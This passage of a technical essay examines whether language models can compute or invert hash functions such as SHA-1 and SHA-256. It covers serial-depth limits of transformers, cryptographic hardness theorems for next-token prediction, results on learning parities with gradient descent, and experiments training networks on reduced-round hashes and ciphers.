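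But there's no reason a layer should correspond to exactly one round. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a finer measure from complexity theory, *circuit depth*. A computation's circuit depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each needing the result of the one before, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that performs the computation. They calculate that one forward pass of Google's Gemma 3 27B has a depth of at most 11,662.

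The model also has essentially the same depth of computation available for every digit of the hash. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and can return to the bottom only through the tokens of the text. When those tokens are the digits of a hash, they contain none of the intermediate results that the model would need to continue the calculation.

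*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts depth in gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. SHA-256 works on 32-bit numbers throughout, so each addition takes one gate. A round needs only a handful of gates in sequence, and 64 rounds need a few hundred. The paper calculates a depth of at most 1,954 gates for Gemma 3 1B, a small model with 26 layers. By this count, the model easily has enough depth to compute the SHA-256 hash of a short password.

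The gate count probably makes the hash look too easy to compute, however. Much of a layer's depth goes into adding up long lists of numbers, and a network would have to build exact 32-bit addition out of operations meant for something else. Sheffield and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure can be misleading. For DeepSeek's 61-layer model, it counts thousands of gates in a repeated normalization step that couldn't do much useful work, because the step handles only 16 numbers at a time. Depth alone therefore doesn't show whether a model this size can compute one SHA-256 hash in a forward pass.

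Marcus's example is much further out of reach. SHA-1 has 80 rounds, so 500 hashes take 40,000 rounds in sequence. Sheffield and colleagues say no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth of more than 17,000 gates, and the hashes would need more than twice that even at one gate per round. They expect the depth of standard transformers to double only every three to four years if current trends continue. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Other designs could exceed this limit. For example, a model that fed its internal state back into its first layer 1,000 times before producing a token would have 1,000 times the depth.

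A model could also avoid the depth problem with a lookup table. Any function has a shallow circuit that lists the answer for every possible input, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the circuit's size to exclude this. For short inputs, the table can be small enough to store. There are about 2.2 billion six-character strings of lowercase letters and digits, such as "abc123". A table of their SHA-1 hashes after 500 iterations would take about 44 gigabytes, which is small next to 1.6 trillion parameters. A table for sixteen-character strings would need about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> entries.

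Trying many candidates adds very little depth, because a network can hash them all in parallel. The searcher in the password example therefore needs only slightly more depth than the hasher, but about a million times as many operations. That is very roughly 100 billion single-bit operations, about as many as the arithmetic operations DeepSeek's model does per token. With a list this short, the inversion barrier is mainly a problem of size, so a large enough network could overcome it, but no network could do so with 2<sup>128</sup> candidates.

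Marcus accepted that a large enough network could compute SHA-1, but he couldn't see how one would learn to. A program that gets any step of SHA-1 slightly wrong produces a completely wrong hash. Training improves a network through many small adjustments, and he saw no way for an almost correct version to have a lower loss than a useless one. If he is right, someone could set a deep enough network's parameters by hand to compute SHA-1, but training would never reach those parameters. A trained network of the same size would then have a loss of 160 bits on each new hash, even with the plaintext directly before it.

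## Theorems on what an efficient next-token predictor cannot do

Several theorems limit next-token prediction however a developer trains the model. They all concern the cost of computing next-token probabilities. The chain rule, which gives one factor per token, guarantees that these probabilities exist. But to compute one directly from the probabilities of whole texts, a program has to add up every text that begins in a given way:

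$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{\text{total probability of texts that begin } x_1 \ldots x_i}{\text{total probability of texts that begin } x_1 \ldots x_{i-1}}$$

If 100 binary digits are still to come, the sum in the denominator can have 2<sup>100</sup> terms. Many sources allow a shortcut. For fair coin flips, the ratio is always 1/2. The theorems describe sources that have no efficient shortcut if certain standard conjectures are true. "Efficient" means in polynomial time, as in the definition of a one-way function.

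### The factoring argument

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) contains a short proof about prime factors. A program multiplies two random primes of a given length and prints a line such as "The prime factors of 8633 are 89 × 97." Every step is efficient, including finding the primes, because the program can draw random numbers and test each one until it has two primes.

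Suppose an efficient predictor had nearly the right probabilities for such lines. Anyone could then factor a product m of two random primes as follows:

1. Start a text with "The prime factors of m are".
2. Draw the next token from the predictor's probabilities, append it, and repeat until the line is complete.
3. Multiply the two numbers to check the answer.

The program could have printed this opening, so the predictor would nearly always continue it with the right factors. But nobody has published an efficient way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer. If no efficient way exists, then no such predictor exists either.

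Cao and Vempala assume that, for long enough primes, no efficient algorithm finds the factors more than 1% of the time. They conclude that, on long enough lines, the output of any efficient next-token model is at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the program's output. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same text. Gabriel Wu had already used factoring to make this point in a 2023 blog post, *Theoretical limitations of autoregressive models*.

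The main theorem of Cao and Vempala's paper is compatible with this proof, although the two seem to conflict. It concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design that updates an internal memory as it processes each token. The theorem states that minimizing log loss yields a network whose output no small test can distinguish from real text by examining k tokens at a time. Multiplying the factors and comparing the result with m is a small test, so a network that passed it would have to factor. The theorem bounds the network's size by a polynomial in k but its running time only by an exponential, since the construction goes through every possible continuation of k tokens. A network with that much time could factor by trying all the candidates.

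### Exact probabilities and hard puzzles

In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021), Lin, Jaech and colleagues proved a limit on models that can efficiently compute their next-token probabilities. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024), Kim, Thonet and colleagues adapted the idea to filtered text. For example, a model might write a puzzle, such as a logical formula, and then try to guess variable values that make it true. A filter can easily check each guess and keep only the texts with a correct solution. Kim and colleagues proved that, if P differs from NP, there are cases like this in which no efficient next-token model has exactly the distribution of the filtered texts.

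If such a model existed, multiplying its next-token probabilities along a formula would give the probability that a filtered text begins with that formula. This probability is zero if the formula has no solution, because the filter rejects it, and above zero for any other formula that the original model can write. The model could therefore be used to decide efficiently which of these formulas have solutions, and an efficient method for all formulas would mean that P equals NP.

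This proof needs a weaker assumption than the factoring argument, but it only rules out an exact match, which no trained model achieves. It does not rule out a model that gives every unsolvable formula a probability of one in a trillion. Producing the filtered text may also take a lot of computation, because the filter might reject almost every guess. The factoring argument assumes that *typical* products are hard to factor, which is not known to follow from P ≠ NP. But it also rules out good approximations, and it does so for text that a laptop can print in a fraction of a second.

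### Next-block pseudoentropy

Factoring is one example, and *Characterizing Pseudoentropy and Simplifying Pseudorandom Generator Constructions* (Vadhan and Zheng, 2012) gives the general criterion, which relates next-block pseudoentropy to the difficulty of sampling one part of a text given another. *Unifying Computational Entropies via Kullback–Leibler Divergence* (Agrawal, Chen and colleagues, 2019) discusses what this means for token-by-token generation. Arnon and colleagues credit the result to these two papers and give a formal statement and proof.

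To define next-block pseudoentropy, take a text Y<sub>1</sub>…Y<sub>n</sub> from the source and pick a position i at random. A tester receives the real tokens before that position, followed by either the real token Y<sub>i</sub> or a random stand-in Z<sub>i</sub>, whose probabilities may depend on the earlier tokens. The stand-ins pass if no efficient tester can tell them from the real tokens noticeably better than chance. The next-block pseudoentropy is the total entropy of the most random stand-ins that pass. Subtracting the true entropy of the text gives the *next-block pseudoentropy gap*:

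$$\text{gap} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(Z_i \mid Y_{<i}) - H(Y)$$

The gap is never negative, because the real tokens can serve as their own stand-ins. The gap is zero for a list of coin flips. In the earlier example of a million pseudorandom bits made from a 256-bit seed, coin flips can serve as stand-ins at every position, so the gap is at least 1,000,000 − 256 = 999,744 bits.

According to the theorem, if the gap is δ bits, the best efficient program for generating a source's text token by token has an error of about δ bits. At each step, the program may use only the text so far and fresh random numbers. Its error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a predictor is the loss above the entropy floor. The limit applies to predictors too, because drawing tokens from a predictor's probabilities turns it into a generator. The theorem allows a separately designed circuit for every position,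 so no choice of architecture or training method can avoid this limit.

The gap therefore measures only the inversion barrier. An informational barrier raises the true entropy along with the pseudoentropy. An evaluation barrier adds nothing to the gap, because an efficient program in this sense has time to compute a hash. A learning barrier also adds nothing, because the theorem is about whether a good predictor exists, not whether training would find it.

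Now apply this to a one-way function f. Let X be n random bits, and let the text be f(X) followed by X. The entropy is n bits, because X determines the whole text. Suppose that, given f(X), an efficient program continues with a valid preimage with probability p. In the real text, applying f to the second half always gives the first half. In the program's text this happens with probability p, and Arnon and colleagues show that its error is therefore at least

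$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

If f(X) comes before X in the text, and efficient programs find a preimage with probability p of at most one in a million, every efficient predictor's average loss is at least 20 bits above the floor. For any one-way function, p eventually falls below 1/n as the input length n grows, and from this the paper derives a gap of at least ½ log<sub>2</sub> n bits. If X comes first, there is essentially no gap, because a program can write random bits for X and then compute f(X).

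A gap of ½ log<sub>2</sub> n is small, about 5 bits for a 2,000-bit text. It has to be small because the theorem covers every one-way function, including those that reveal most of their input and hide only a short piece. A function that hides its whole input can have a much larger gap.

This also limits how much a predictor can gain from greater ability on Yudkowsky's examples. A predictor with unlimited computing power could avoid the loss on a truly one-way function, but no efficient predictor can, even one far above human level. More ability lowers the loss only on problems that are too hard for people but feasible for a machine, such as factoring a product of two ten-digit primes, which a computer can do almost instantly.

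### Prediction and compression

Researchers often equate predicting text with compressing it. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that next-token prediction is equivalent to *monotone* compression, meaning that if one text comes before another alphabetically, its compressed version also comes first.

A standard method called arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a monotone compressor. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible texts in alphabetical order and gives each a stretch as long as its probability. The code for a text is the first few binary digits of the midpoint of its stretch. If the only possible texts are "aa", "ab" and "b", with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the midpoints are 0.25, 0.625 and 0.875, and the codes are 01, 101 and 111. Likely texts get short codes, and no code is more than 2 bits longer than the predictor's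 log loss on that text.

The opposite direction starts from a monotone compressor and decodes random bits into random texts. If a text's code has L bits, the text appears with probability at least 2<sup>−L</sup>. All texts with the same opening are consecutive in alphabetical order, so the random strings that decode to them are consecutive too. A program can find both ends of this block by binary search, and the size of the block gives the probability of the opening. The probability of a next token is the ratio of two block sizes. If the compressor didn't preserve the order, texts with the same opening could have codes scattered anywhere, and this search would fail.

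Pseudorandom text shows why the order matters. Suppose a text consists of a pseudorandom generator's output followed by its seed. A compressor can keep only the seed, because the decompressor can run the generator again, so the compressed length is exactly the entropy. But a next-token predictor has to predict the output before it sees the seed. It loses about 1 bit on each bit of output, so its excess loss grows in proportion to the length of the text. Mazor and colleagues prove that one-way functions separate prediction from compression in general. If even a slightly weaker kind of one-way function didn't exist, any efficient compressor would yield a nearly equivalent predictor, at least for text that an efficient program can produce.

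They use monotonicity to explain why language models make good compressors while ordinary compressors have made poor language models in experiments. They also describe another possible cause. The earlier method for building a model from a compressor compared code lengths in whole bits, so it could only give tokens weights that were powers of two, which can add some error at every token. The theorems don't show which cause matters more.

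### Private state, insertion and intermediate steps

An ordinary program can print a product before its primes because it keeps the primes in memory. A transformer has no such private memory. It may store results from earlier forward passes to save time, but it could recompute all of them from the visible text.

Arnon and colleagues prove that if a generator can also pass k private bits from each token to the next, a generator without private memory can imitate it by being roughly 2<sup>k</sup> times larger. The imitator runs many simulated copies of the original and uses the ones that agree with the visible text to estimate the private bits. For 10 private bits, the factor is about a thousand. For a 256-bit seed, this method is infeasible. They prove that methods which estimate the private bits from independent samples need a number of samples proportional to 2<sup>k</sup>, but they don't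 rule out more efficient methods of other kinds. They also conclude that a generator with very little private memory can't faithfully produce the output of a pseudorandom generator without outside tools.

A model can also get around the limit by writing in a different order. The Insertion Transformer, which Stern, Chan and colleagues introduced in 2019, can add a token anywhere in the text. To produce "8633, 89, 97", it could write the two primes first and then insert their product before them. This works for any one-way function. If the model also predicted existing lines in this order, its total loss could be close to the entropy floor.

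Pseudorandom strings are harder because they have no convenient order. Arnon and colleagues prove that an efficient generator without private memory fails on them in every order fixed in advance, not just from left to right. But they also construct a special pseudorandom generator whose output a model can write by insertion:

1. The model writes t groups of t random bits. Whether a group has an odd or even number of ones gives one bit of a seed.
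2. It recomputes the seed from these groups and appends the output of an ordinary pseudorandom generator.
3. Next to each of the original random bits, it inserts a new random bit, on the left or the right at random.

The model can see the seed while it needs it, but the finished text hides it. If two neighbouring bits are 0 and 1, nobody can tell which was there first, and one such pair hides whether its group had an odd or even number of ones. The probability that a group has no such pair is 2<sup>−t</sup>. But the paper also describes text that, under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, an ordinary program can produce efficiently and an insertion model can't. That example needs a token list that grows exponentially with the length of the text, and the paper leaves open whether a smaller list would be enough.

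Intermediate steps can have the same effect as insertion. A model can choose two primes in its working, multiply them, and then print the product followed by the primes. If software deletes the working, the remaining line is just like one from the original program. The theorems don't rule this out, because they apply only to models that write the finished text and nothing else. For the same reason, they don't cover a method that Yang, Zhou and colleagues studied in 2026, in which a left-to-right model labels each token with its position and software then puts the tokens in order.

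All these methods let a model make up its own primes. Private memory and insertion don't help it continue a line that starts with somebody else's product, because the memory contains nothing about which primes that person chose and the product is already fixed. Intermediate steps give the model more time to factor, so it can handle larger numbers than it could in one forward pass. But if factoring takes more than polynomial time, no polynomial number of steps will be enough for long products.

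### What the theorems leave open for a fixed model

Apart from the result about logical formulas, these limits assume that one-way functions exist or that factoring is hard, and neither has been proved. They need an assumption of this kind because Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that if every efficient function could be inverted on typical inputs, an efficient generator could write any efficiently produced text token by token.

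The theorems also show only that an efficient predictor fails beyond some length, without saying what that length is. Cao and Vempala introduce their argument with the number 49990139543, which a laptop can factor by trying the roughly 20,000 primes below its square root. A model could memorize the factors of shorter numbers instead of calculating them. For example, the 143 three-digit primes form only 10,296 products of two primes.

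An "efficient" predictor can also be impractical. One that takes n<sup>20</sup> operations on a text of n tokens counts as efficient, although it would need 10<sup>40</sup> operations for 100 tokens. So even if a source has a small gap, there may be no predictor for it that is practical to run. Finzi and colleagues' time-bounded entropy is better suited to a particular model because it sets a definite limit on computation.

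One part of the argument applies to a fixed model and a fixed length, because a good predictor can be used to invert the function. If a model gave the correct factors of a product of two random 300-digit primes a probability of one in a million, someone could draw a few million continuations, check each by multiplication, and very likely factor the number. No published method can feasibly factor such a product. If no feasible method exists, the model's loss on the factors of a typical product must be more than 20 bits, even though the product determines them.

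## Why examples of a hash do not teach the hash

Training may never find a good predictor for a text, even if one exists. Marcus doubted that training could find a network that computes SHA-1, because an almost correct network would predict no better than a useless one. Results from cryptography and the theory of gradient descent support his doubt for whole families of functions, although SHA-1 and SHA-256 are a special case.

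### Predicting a pseudorandom function would break it

*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) shows how to build a pseudorandom function from a pseudorandom generator that turns k bits into 2k bits. Each bit of the function's input determines which half of the generator's output to keep. For an input that begins 01, the function runs the generator on the secret key and keeps the left half for the 0. It then runs the generator on that half, keeps the right half for the 1, and continues to the end of the input. The last half kept is the output. A 128-bit input takes 128 runs of the generator, so the function has a small circuit, and a network with the key stored in its parameters could compute it.

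Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish this function from one with completely random outputs. The proof arranges the strings in a tree, with the key at the root and the outputs at the leaves, and replaces one level at a time with truly random strings. Once the leaves are random, so is the function. A test that could distinguish the original tree from this final one would also have to distinguish the trees before and after one of the replacements. Those two trees differ only in whether one level holds the generator's output or random bits, so the test would break the generator.

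A learner that could predict new outputs would be a test of this kind. Goldreich and colleagues set the learner an exam in which it requests the outputs for as many inputs as it has time for, then names a new input. It is given either the true output or a random string, with equal probability, and must decide which it has received. If the function were truly random, the earlier outputs would contain no information about the new one, so the learner would be right exactly half the time. A learner that did noticeably better on the pseudorandom function would therefore have distinguished it from a random one.

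The same argument works for log loss. On a random 128-bit string, no predictor has an average loss below 128 bits. If training on examples gave a predictor with an average loss of 120 bits on new outputs, anyone could use the loss to tell the function from a random one. The learner here includes the whole training run, whatever the architecture. A language model is also in a weaker position than the learner in the exam, because it can't choose its examples.

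Two or three examples would normally contain enough information to determine a 128-bit key, but there are far too many keys to try.

The 1983 proof assumes a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output, but the later journal version of *How to Construct Random Functions* assumes only that some one-way function exists.

### Simple functions and public keys

Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that classes of functions much simpler than small circuits in general also contain unlearnable functions. These classes are logical formulas, finite automata (machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states), and threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which Kearns and Valiant describe as simplified neural networks. An efficient learner for any of these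 classes could break the RSA cryptosystem, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing. The learner may use any representation that a computer can evaluate efficiently, so a larger network wouldn't help.

Their argument uses public-key cryptography. Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, and keeps a secret, the trapdoor, that lets her decrypt them quickly. Eve, who wants to read Alice's messages, can use the program to encrypt as many messages as she likes and write down each ciphertext followed by its plaintext. These pairs are examples of decryption. If Eve could learn from them how to decrypt Alice's messages, the cryptosystem would be useless.

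Eve's list puts the output first, as Yudkowsky's hashes do, but it is hard to predict for a different reason. A network with Alice's trapdoor stored in its parameters could decrypt every line, so a good predictor exists but is hard to learn. Nobody knows of a trapdoor for SHA-256, so there is no reason to expect that a small network could invert it.

These theorems are about a class of formulas as a whole. They show that some formulas chosen with cryptography in mind are unlearnable, but most formulas that people write could still be easy to learn.

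### Why the gradient barely depends on the answer

Some results about gradient descent, the method that trains language models, do not rely on cryptographic assumptions. They use a much simpler function, the *parity* of a hidden set of bits. Each input x is a string of n random bits, and S is a hidden subset of the positions. The label χ<sub>S</sub>(x) is +1 if an even number of the bits in S are ones, and −1 if an odd number are.

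An ordinary algorithm can learn S easily. Each labelled string gives one linear equation about which positions belong to S, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can usually find S from a few more than n examples.

Gradient descent has trouble because different parities are uncorrelated:

$$\mathbb{E}_x[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_T(x)] = 0 \quad \text{whenever } S \neq T$$

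The product of the two labels is the parity of the positions that are in only one of the subsets, because positions in both cancel. If S and T differ, there is at least one such position, and its bit is a fair coin flip, so the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A network that used 14 of the 15 hidden positions would therefore be right only half the time, as Marcus suspected of an almost correct SHA-1.

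Now let p(x) be the network's output and g(x) the rate at which that output changes when one parameter changes. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for that parameter is

$$\mathbb{E}_x[p\,g] - \mathbb{E}_x[\chi_S\,g]$$

Only the second term depends on which subset is the hidden one. The 2<sup>n</sup> parities behave like perpendicular axes of length one. The squares of a vector's coordinates add up to its squared length, and in the same way

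$$\sum_S \big(\mathbb{E}_x[\chi_S\,g]\big)^2 = \mathbb{E}_x[g^2]$$

All 2<sup>n</sup> possible subsets have to share this fixed total, so the average share is 𝔼[g²]/2<sup>n</sup>. Adding up over the parameters gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove for any network:

$$\text{variance of the gradient across targets} \le \frac{G^2}{2^n}$$

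Here G² is the average squared length of the vector of all these rates of change. The theorem also covers the log loss for a choice between two labels.

With n = 30 there are about 1.07 billion subsets. The part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/2<sup>15</sup>, or G/32,768. If the training program estimates the gradient from 1,024 random examples, the sampling error is very roughly G/32, about a thousand times larger. At n = 100, the part that depends on the target is typically at most about G/10<sup>15</sup>, far below the relative precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

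Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested this on a network with one hidden layer, large enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the strings got longer. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing in any reasonable time.

### How firm the lower bounds are

A small variance at each point doesn't prove that training fails, because a computer with perfect precision could in principle use even a tiny signal. The proofs therefore have to assume some error in the gradient. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume an error that is much smaller than machine precision but otherwise arbitrary. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that a closely related theorem holds only for certain adversarial errors, which don't include ordinary rounding errors.

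Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, avoid this problem by assuming random noise. They consider gradient descent that averages over all possible examples, with noise whose variance is at least 2<sup>−n/10</sup>. For large enough n, a network of polynomial size can't learn parities in fewer than 2<sup>n/10</sup> steps. At n = 1,000 that is 2<sup>100</sup> steps, more than anyone could run. But at n = 30 the formula gives only eight steps, so the theorem doesn't explain the failure found experimentally at 30 bits.

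The averaging is essential, because Abbe and Sandon also prove that gradient descent can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities, if it uses one example per step and starts from a specially designed network. The network is built to copy each example into its parameters and process it there, so training in effect runs another algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. Nobody has a practical reason to train this way, but the result means that no proof can rule out gradient descent in general without restricting the starting point, the noise or the number of examples per step.

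### Parities of a few bits

Gradient descent does much better when only a few positions matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of k hidden bits out of n. For every combination they tried with n up to 30 and k up to 4, at least a fifth of the runs at some learning rate solved the problem within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. Their transformers needed larger batches of examples than most of the other networks.

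The variance bound helps explain this. If the target is one of M uncorrelated functions, the bound is G²/M, and M is much smaller when k is small.

| Hidden parity among 30 bits | Possible targets | Upper bound on the typical signal |
|---|---|---|
| Two bits | 435 | G/21 |
| Three bits | 4,060 | G/64 |
| Four bits | 27,405 | G/166 |
| Any subset | 1.07 billion | G/32,768 |

For most of training the loss hardly moved, and then it dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that the network was steadily strengthening its use of the right positions long before its predictions improved. None of a million runs succeeded almost at once, as some would have if the network were searching at random. A flat loss is therefore weak evidence that a network is learning nothing, though it is stronger evidence when the target could involve any of the input bits, because there is then almost no signal to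 learn from.

The growth in training time was also steeper for longer strings, so the 30-bit results may make larger problems look easier than they are. Researchers believe that when some labels are wrong, *every* algorithm needs a number of steps that grows roughly as n to a power proportional to k. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption.

### Learning from worked steps

This changes if the text includes the intermediate steps. Suppose the hidden positions are 3, 8, 17 and 26. A worked example gives the string, the parity of bits 3 and 8, the parity of bits 17 and 26, and then the parity of those two results. Each new token depends on only two earlier ones. A network can learn each step separately, and the top row of the table shows how much larger the signal for a two-bit parity can be.

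In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that a simple recurrent network can learn parities of half the input bits in a polynomial number of updates if its training examples include the intermediate steps. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018, on 32-bit strings. It learned nothing in over two million updates without the intermediate steps, but learned the task easily with them.

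In training, the network predicts each step from the *correct* earlier steps, which is called teacher forcing. Next-token prediction does this automatically because the text already contains the correct steps. When the network later generates the steps itself, one mistake can make all the later steps wrong. Wies and colleagues show that the error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 1 in 100,000 at each step, the answer is wrong at most 1% of the time.

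Their result extends to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Such a function has a circuit of polynomial size, and a worked example can list the output of every gate in order, so that each output depends on only a few earlier tokens. The theorem therefore covers pseudorandom functions, which no efficient learner can learn from inputs and outputs alone. Somebody who has the key must still write out the steps.

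*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves the same kind of result for even simpler networks, which only compute a weighted sum of the earlier tokens and choose the token with the highest score. Malach attributes much of the reasoning ability of language models to training on worked steps, and less to the choice of architecture. The drawback is that the working can be long, and he calls the number of intermediate tokens it needs its *length complexity*. For parities, he reduces this number from about n to about log n, but each token is then harder to learn.

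Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity in a single update, given worked examples and teacher forcing. A fixed component of their network already computes the parity of any two bits the network selects, so the network only has to learn which two to select at each step. In experiments with 64-bit strings and 32 hidden positions, the version trained only on final answers did no better than chance. A version trained on its own intermediate steps improved at first but then became unstable, because early mistakes corrupted the later steps. Teacher forcing solved the problem, and so did a filter that held back later steps until the earlier ones were working.

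Two papers extend this theory. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent with teacher forcing can train a one-layer transformer to compute the parity of a whole string step by step. Every position counts in this task, so the difficulty is in computing the answer rather than finding which positions matter. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, conjectures that intermediate steps help in general because they split a function into parts that each depend on only a few inputs.

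SHA-256 can be split up in this way, and some of its operations set every bit of a number to the parity of three other bits. Writing out the full running state after each of the 64 rounds would take 4,096 hexadecimal digits for one block of input. A page that gives a plaintext and its hash normally leaves out these intermediate states, so even a model that had learned from hashes with the steps written out would have to compute the hash in a single forward pass.

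### A function with a published specification

The impossibility results concern an unknown function drawn from a large family, but SHA-256 is a single function with no key. A learner that already contained a SHA-256 program could ignore the examples and predict every new hash correctly. Abbe and Sandon note that a developer can set a network's parameters to compute any known function before training starts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise say that parity is hard only because the subset is random and unknown. For a family with one member, their variance bound is G², which does not rule out learning the function.

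A fixed function can still be hard to learn from examples. Abbe and Sandon show that if gradient descent can't learn a randomly chosen parity, it also can't learn a typical fixed parity from a random starting network, because such a network doesn't favor any particular subset of input positions. They conjecture that training also fails for any function that has almost no correlation with the outputs of random networks. SHA-256 very probably meets that condition. If the conjecture is right, a randomly initialized network trained only on plaintexts and their hashes would never learn to compute it.

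But a language model no longer has random parameters when it is trained on a list of hashes late in training. Its training text includes the official specification of SHA-256 and many programs that implement it. The specification gives, for example, the 64 constants used in the rounds, 2,048 bits in all, which a learner would otherwise have to infer from the hashes. A model might learn the function from this description, and none of the theorems rules that out.

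They don't show that it happens, either. Predicting the next line of a SHA-256 program requires knowing the program, which is much easier than running it inside a forward pass. Other text could teach some of the parts, such as 32-bit addition or hexadecimal notation. But a model that carried out 60 of the 64 rounds correctly would still have essentially the full 256 bits of loss on the hash, so something other than that loss would have to bring the model almost all the way to a working computation. Experiments would be needed to find out whether any training does this.

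A published description also helps with only some kinds of text. The specification of a modern cipher is public, but each key gives a different function, so the theorems still apply to a page of text encrypted under a secret key. A description doesn't solve the problem of a hash that comes before its plaintext either. Eve has the complete encryption program and can make as many examples as she wants, but still can't learn to run it backwards.

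## Neural networks trained on hashes, ciphers and random-number generators

Researchers have trained networks directly on the output of hashes, ciphers and random-number generators. The networks learned some weakened or miniature versions, but no network in the experiments below learned a full-strength hash or cipher.

### Hashes cut to a few rounds

Cryptographers often study a hash function by leaving out most of its rounds. Goncharov (2019), in *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds*, trained networks to invert these shortened versions of MD5, SHA-1, SHA-256 and Keccak, the function behind the SHA-3 standard. Each network received a hash and had to produce a message with that hash.

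Gradient descent can't work through an ordinary hash here, because its bits are either 0 or 1, and a small change to a parameter either has no effect or makes the loss jump. Goncharov therefore replaced the bit operations with smooth formulas that also accept fractions. For example, the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, became a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b. The loss compared the smooth hash of the network's message with the hash the network had received. This gave the networks more help than a language model, which would have only pairs of hashes and plaintexts.

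Most of the networks had one to four fully connected layers of 512 or 1,024 cells, and each pass of training used 1,024 messages. Goncharov tested them on the hashes of 1,024 new random messages. He hashed the networks' answers and counted the wrong bits, and did the same for messages chosen at random.

| Function (full number of rounds) | Rounds kept | Message length | Wrong bits, network | Wrong bits, random message |
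|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 (80) | 1 | 32 bits | 2.9 | 16.1 |
| SHA-1 (80) | 2 | 64 bits | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| SHA-1 (80) | 5 | 160 bits | 64.8 | 80.0 |
| MD5 (64) | 1 | 32 bits | 5.5 | 16.0 |
| MD5 (64) | 4 | 128 bits | 53.1 | 63.9 |
| SHA-256 (64) | 1 | 32 bits | 6.1 | 32.0 |
| SHA-256 (64) | 4 | 128 bits | 110.0 | 128.1 |
| Keccak (24) | 1 | 64 bits | 0 | 120.1 |

The networks did no better than random messages on seven or eight rounds of SHA-1 with messages longer than 160 bits. They also lost their perfect score on Keccak, getting about 44 bits wrong with one round and a 96-bit message.

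Addition caused much of the difficulty. When Goncharov replaced every addition in two-round SHA-1 with an exclusive-or, a network inverted all 1,024 test hashes exactly. An exclusive-or treats each position separately, but an addition carries from one position to the next, so one input bit can affect many output bits.

However, the failures are partly due to the method. Goncharov also tested a network on finding two 32-bit numbers with a given sum, and it got half a bit of the sum wrong on average, even though zero and the sum itself is always a correct answer. His smooth bits also drift toward one half as the operations accumulate, which leaves almost no signal after 20 rounds. He says that conventional search programs do much better on reduced hashes. The experiments therefore don't show how many rounds a better network could invert.

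### Telling a cipher's output from random data

Also in 2019, Aron Gohr gave a network the easier task of recognizing a cipher's output without decrypting it. He used Speck32/64, a small cipher from the US National Security Agency that scrambles 32 bits at a time in 22 rounds. Half of his examples were pairs of ciphertexts whose plaintexts differed in one chosen bit, and the other half were random pairs. Each pair had its own random key, so the network could learn only about the cipher, not about any particular key.

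Benamira, Gerault and colleagues report in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* that Gohr trained on 10 million ciphertext pairs. His network had about 100,000 parameters and was a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. He compared it with a standard tool, a table of how often each difference between the two ciphertexts occurs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

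| Rounds kept (of 22) | Accuracy, difference table | Accuracy, network | Loss saved per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0.25 bits |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 0.04 bits |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | 0.0006 bits |

The last column converts the network's accuracy into log loss. A predictor that guesses loses 1 bit per pair. The column shows how much this loss falls if the predictor instead assigns the network's answer a probability equal to the network's accuracy. The networks for seven and eight rounds needed more elaborate training than the others.

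Surprisingly, the network beat the table. Gohr found that it used more than the difference between the ciphertexts. When he scrambled real pairs without changing their difference, the five-round network could still tell them from unscrambled pairs 70.7% of the time. Benamira and colleagues traced most of its decisions to certain bits of the difference two rounds before the end, which the network could partly infer from the final ciphertexts. They then wrote a program based on the same idea without a neural network. From the same number of pairs, this program reached 93.0%, 78.8% and 60.3% on five, six and seven rounds, and at five rounds it gave the same answer as the network for about 97.6% of pairs.

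So the network had probably rediscovered a form of differential cryptanalysis, an established method that follows differences through a cipher. But Zheng, Zhang and Wang (2024) still described the specific features these networks use as unclear.

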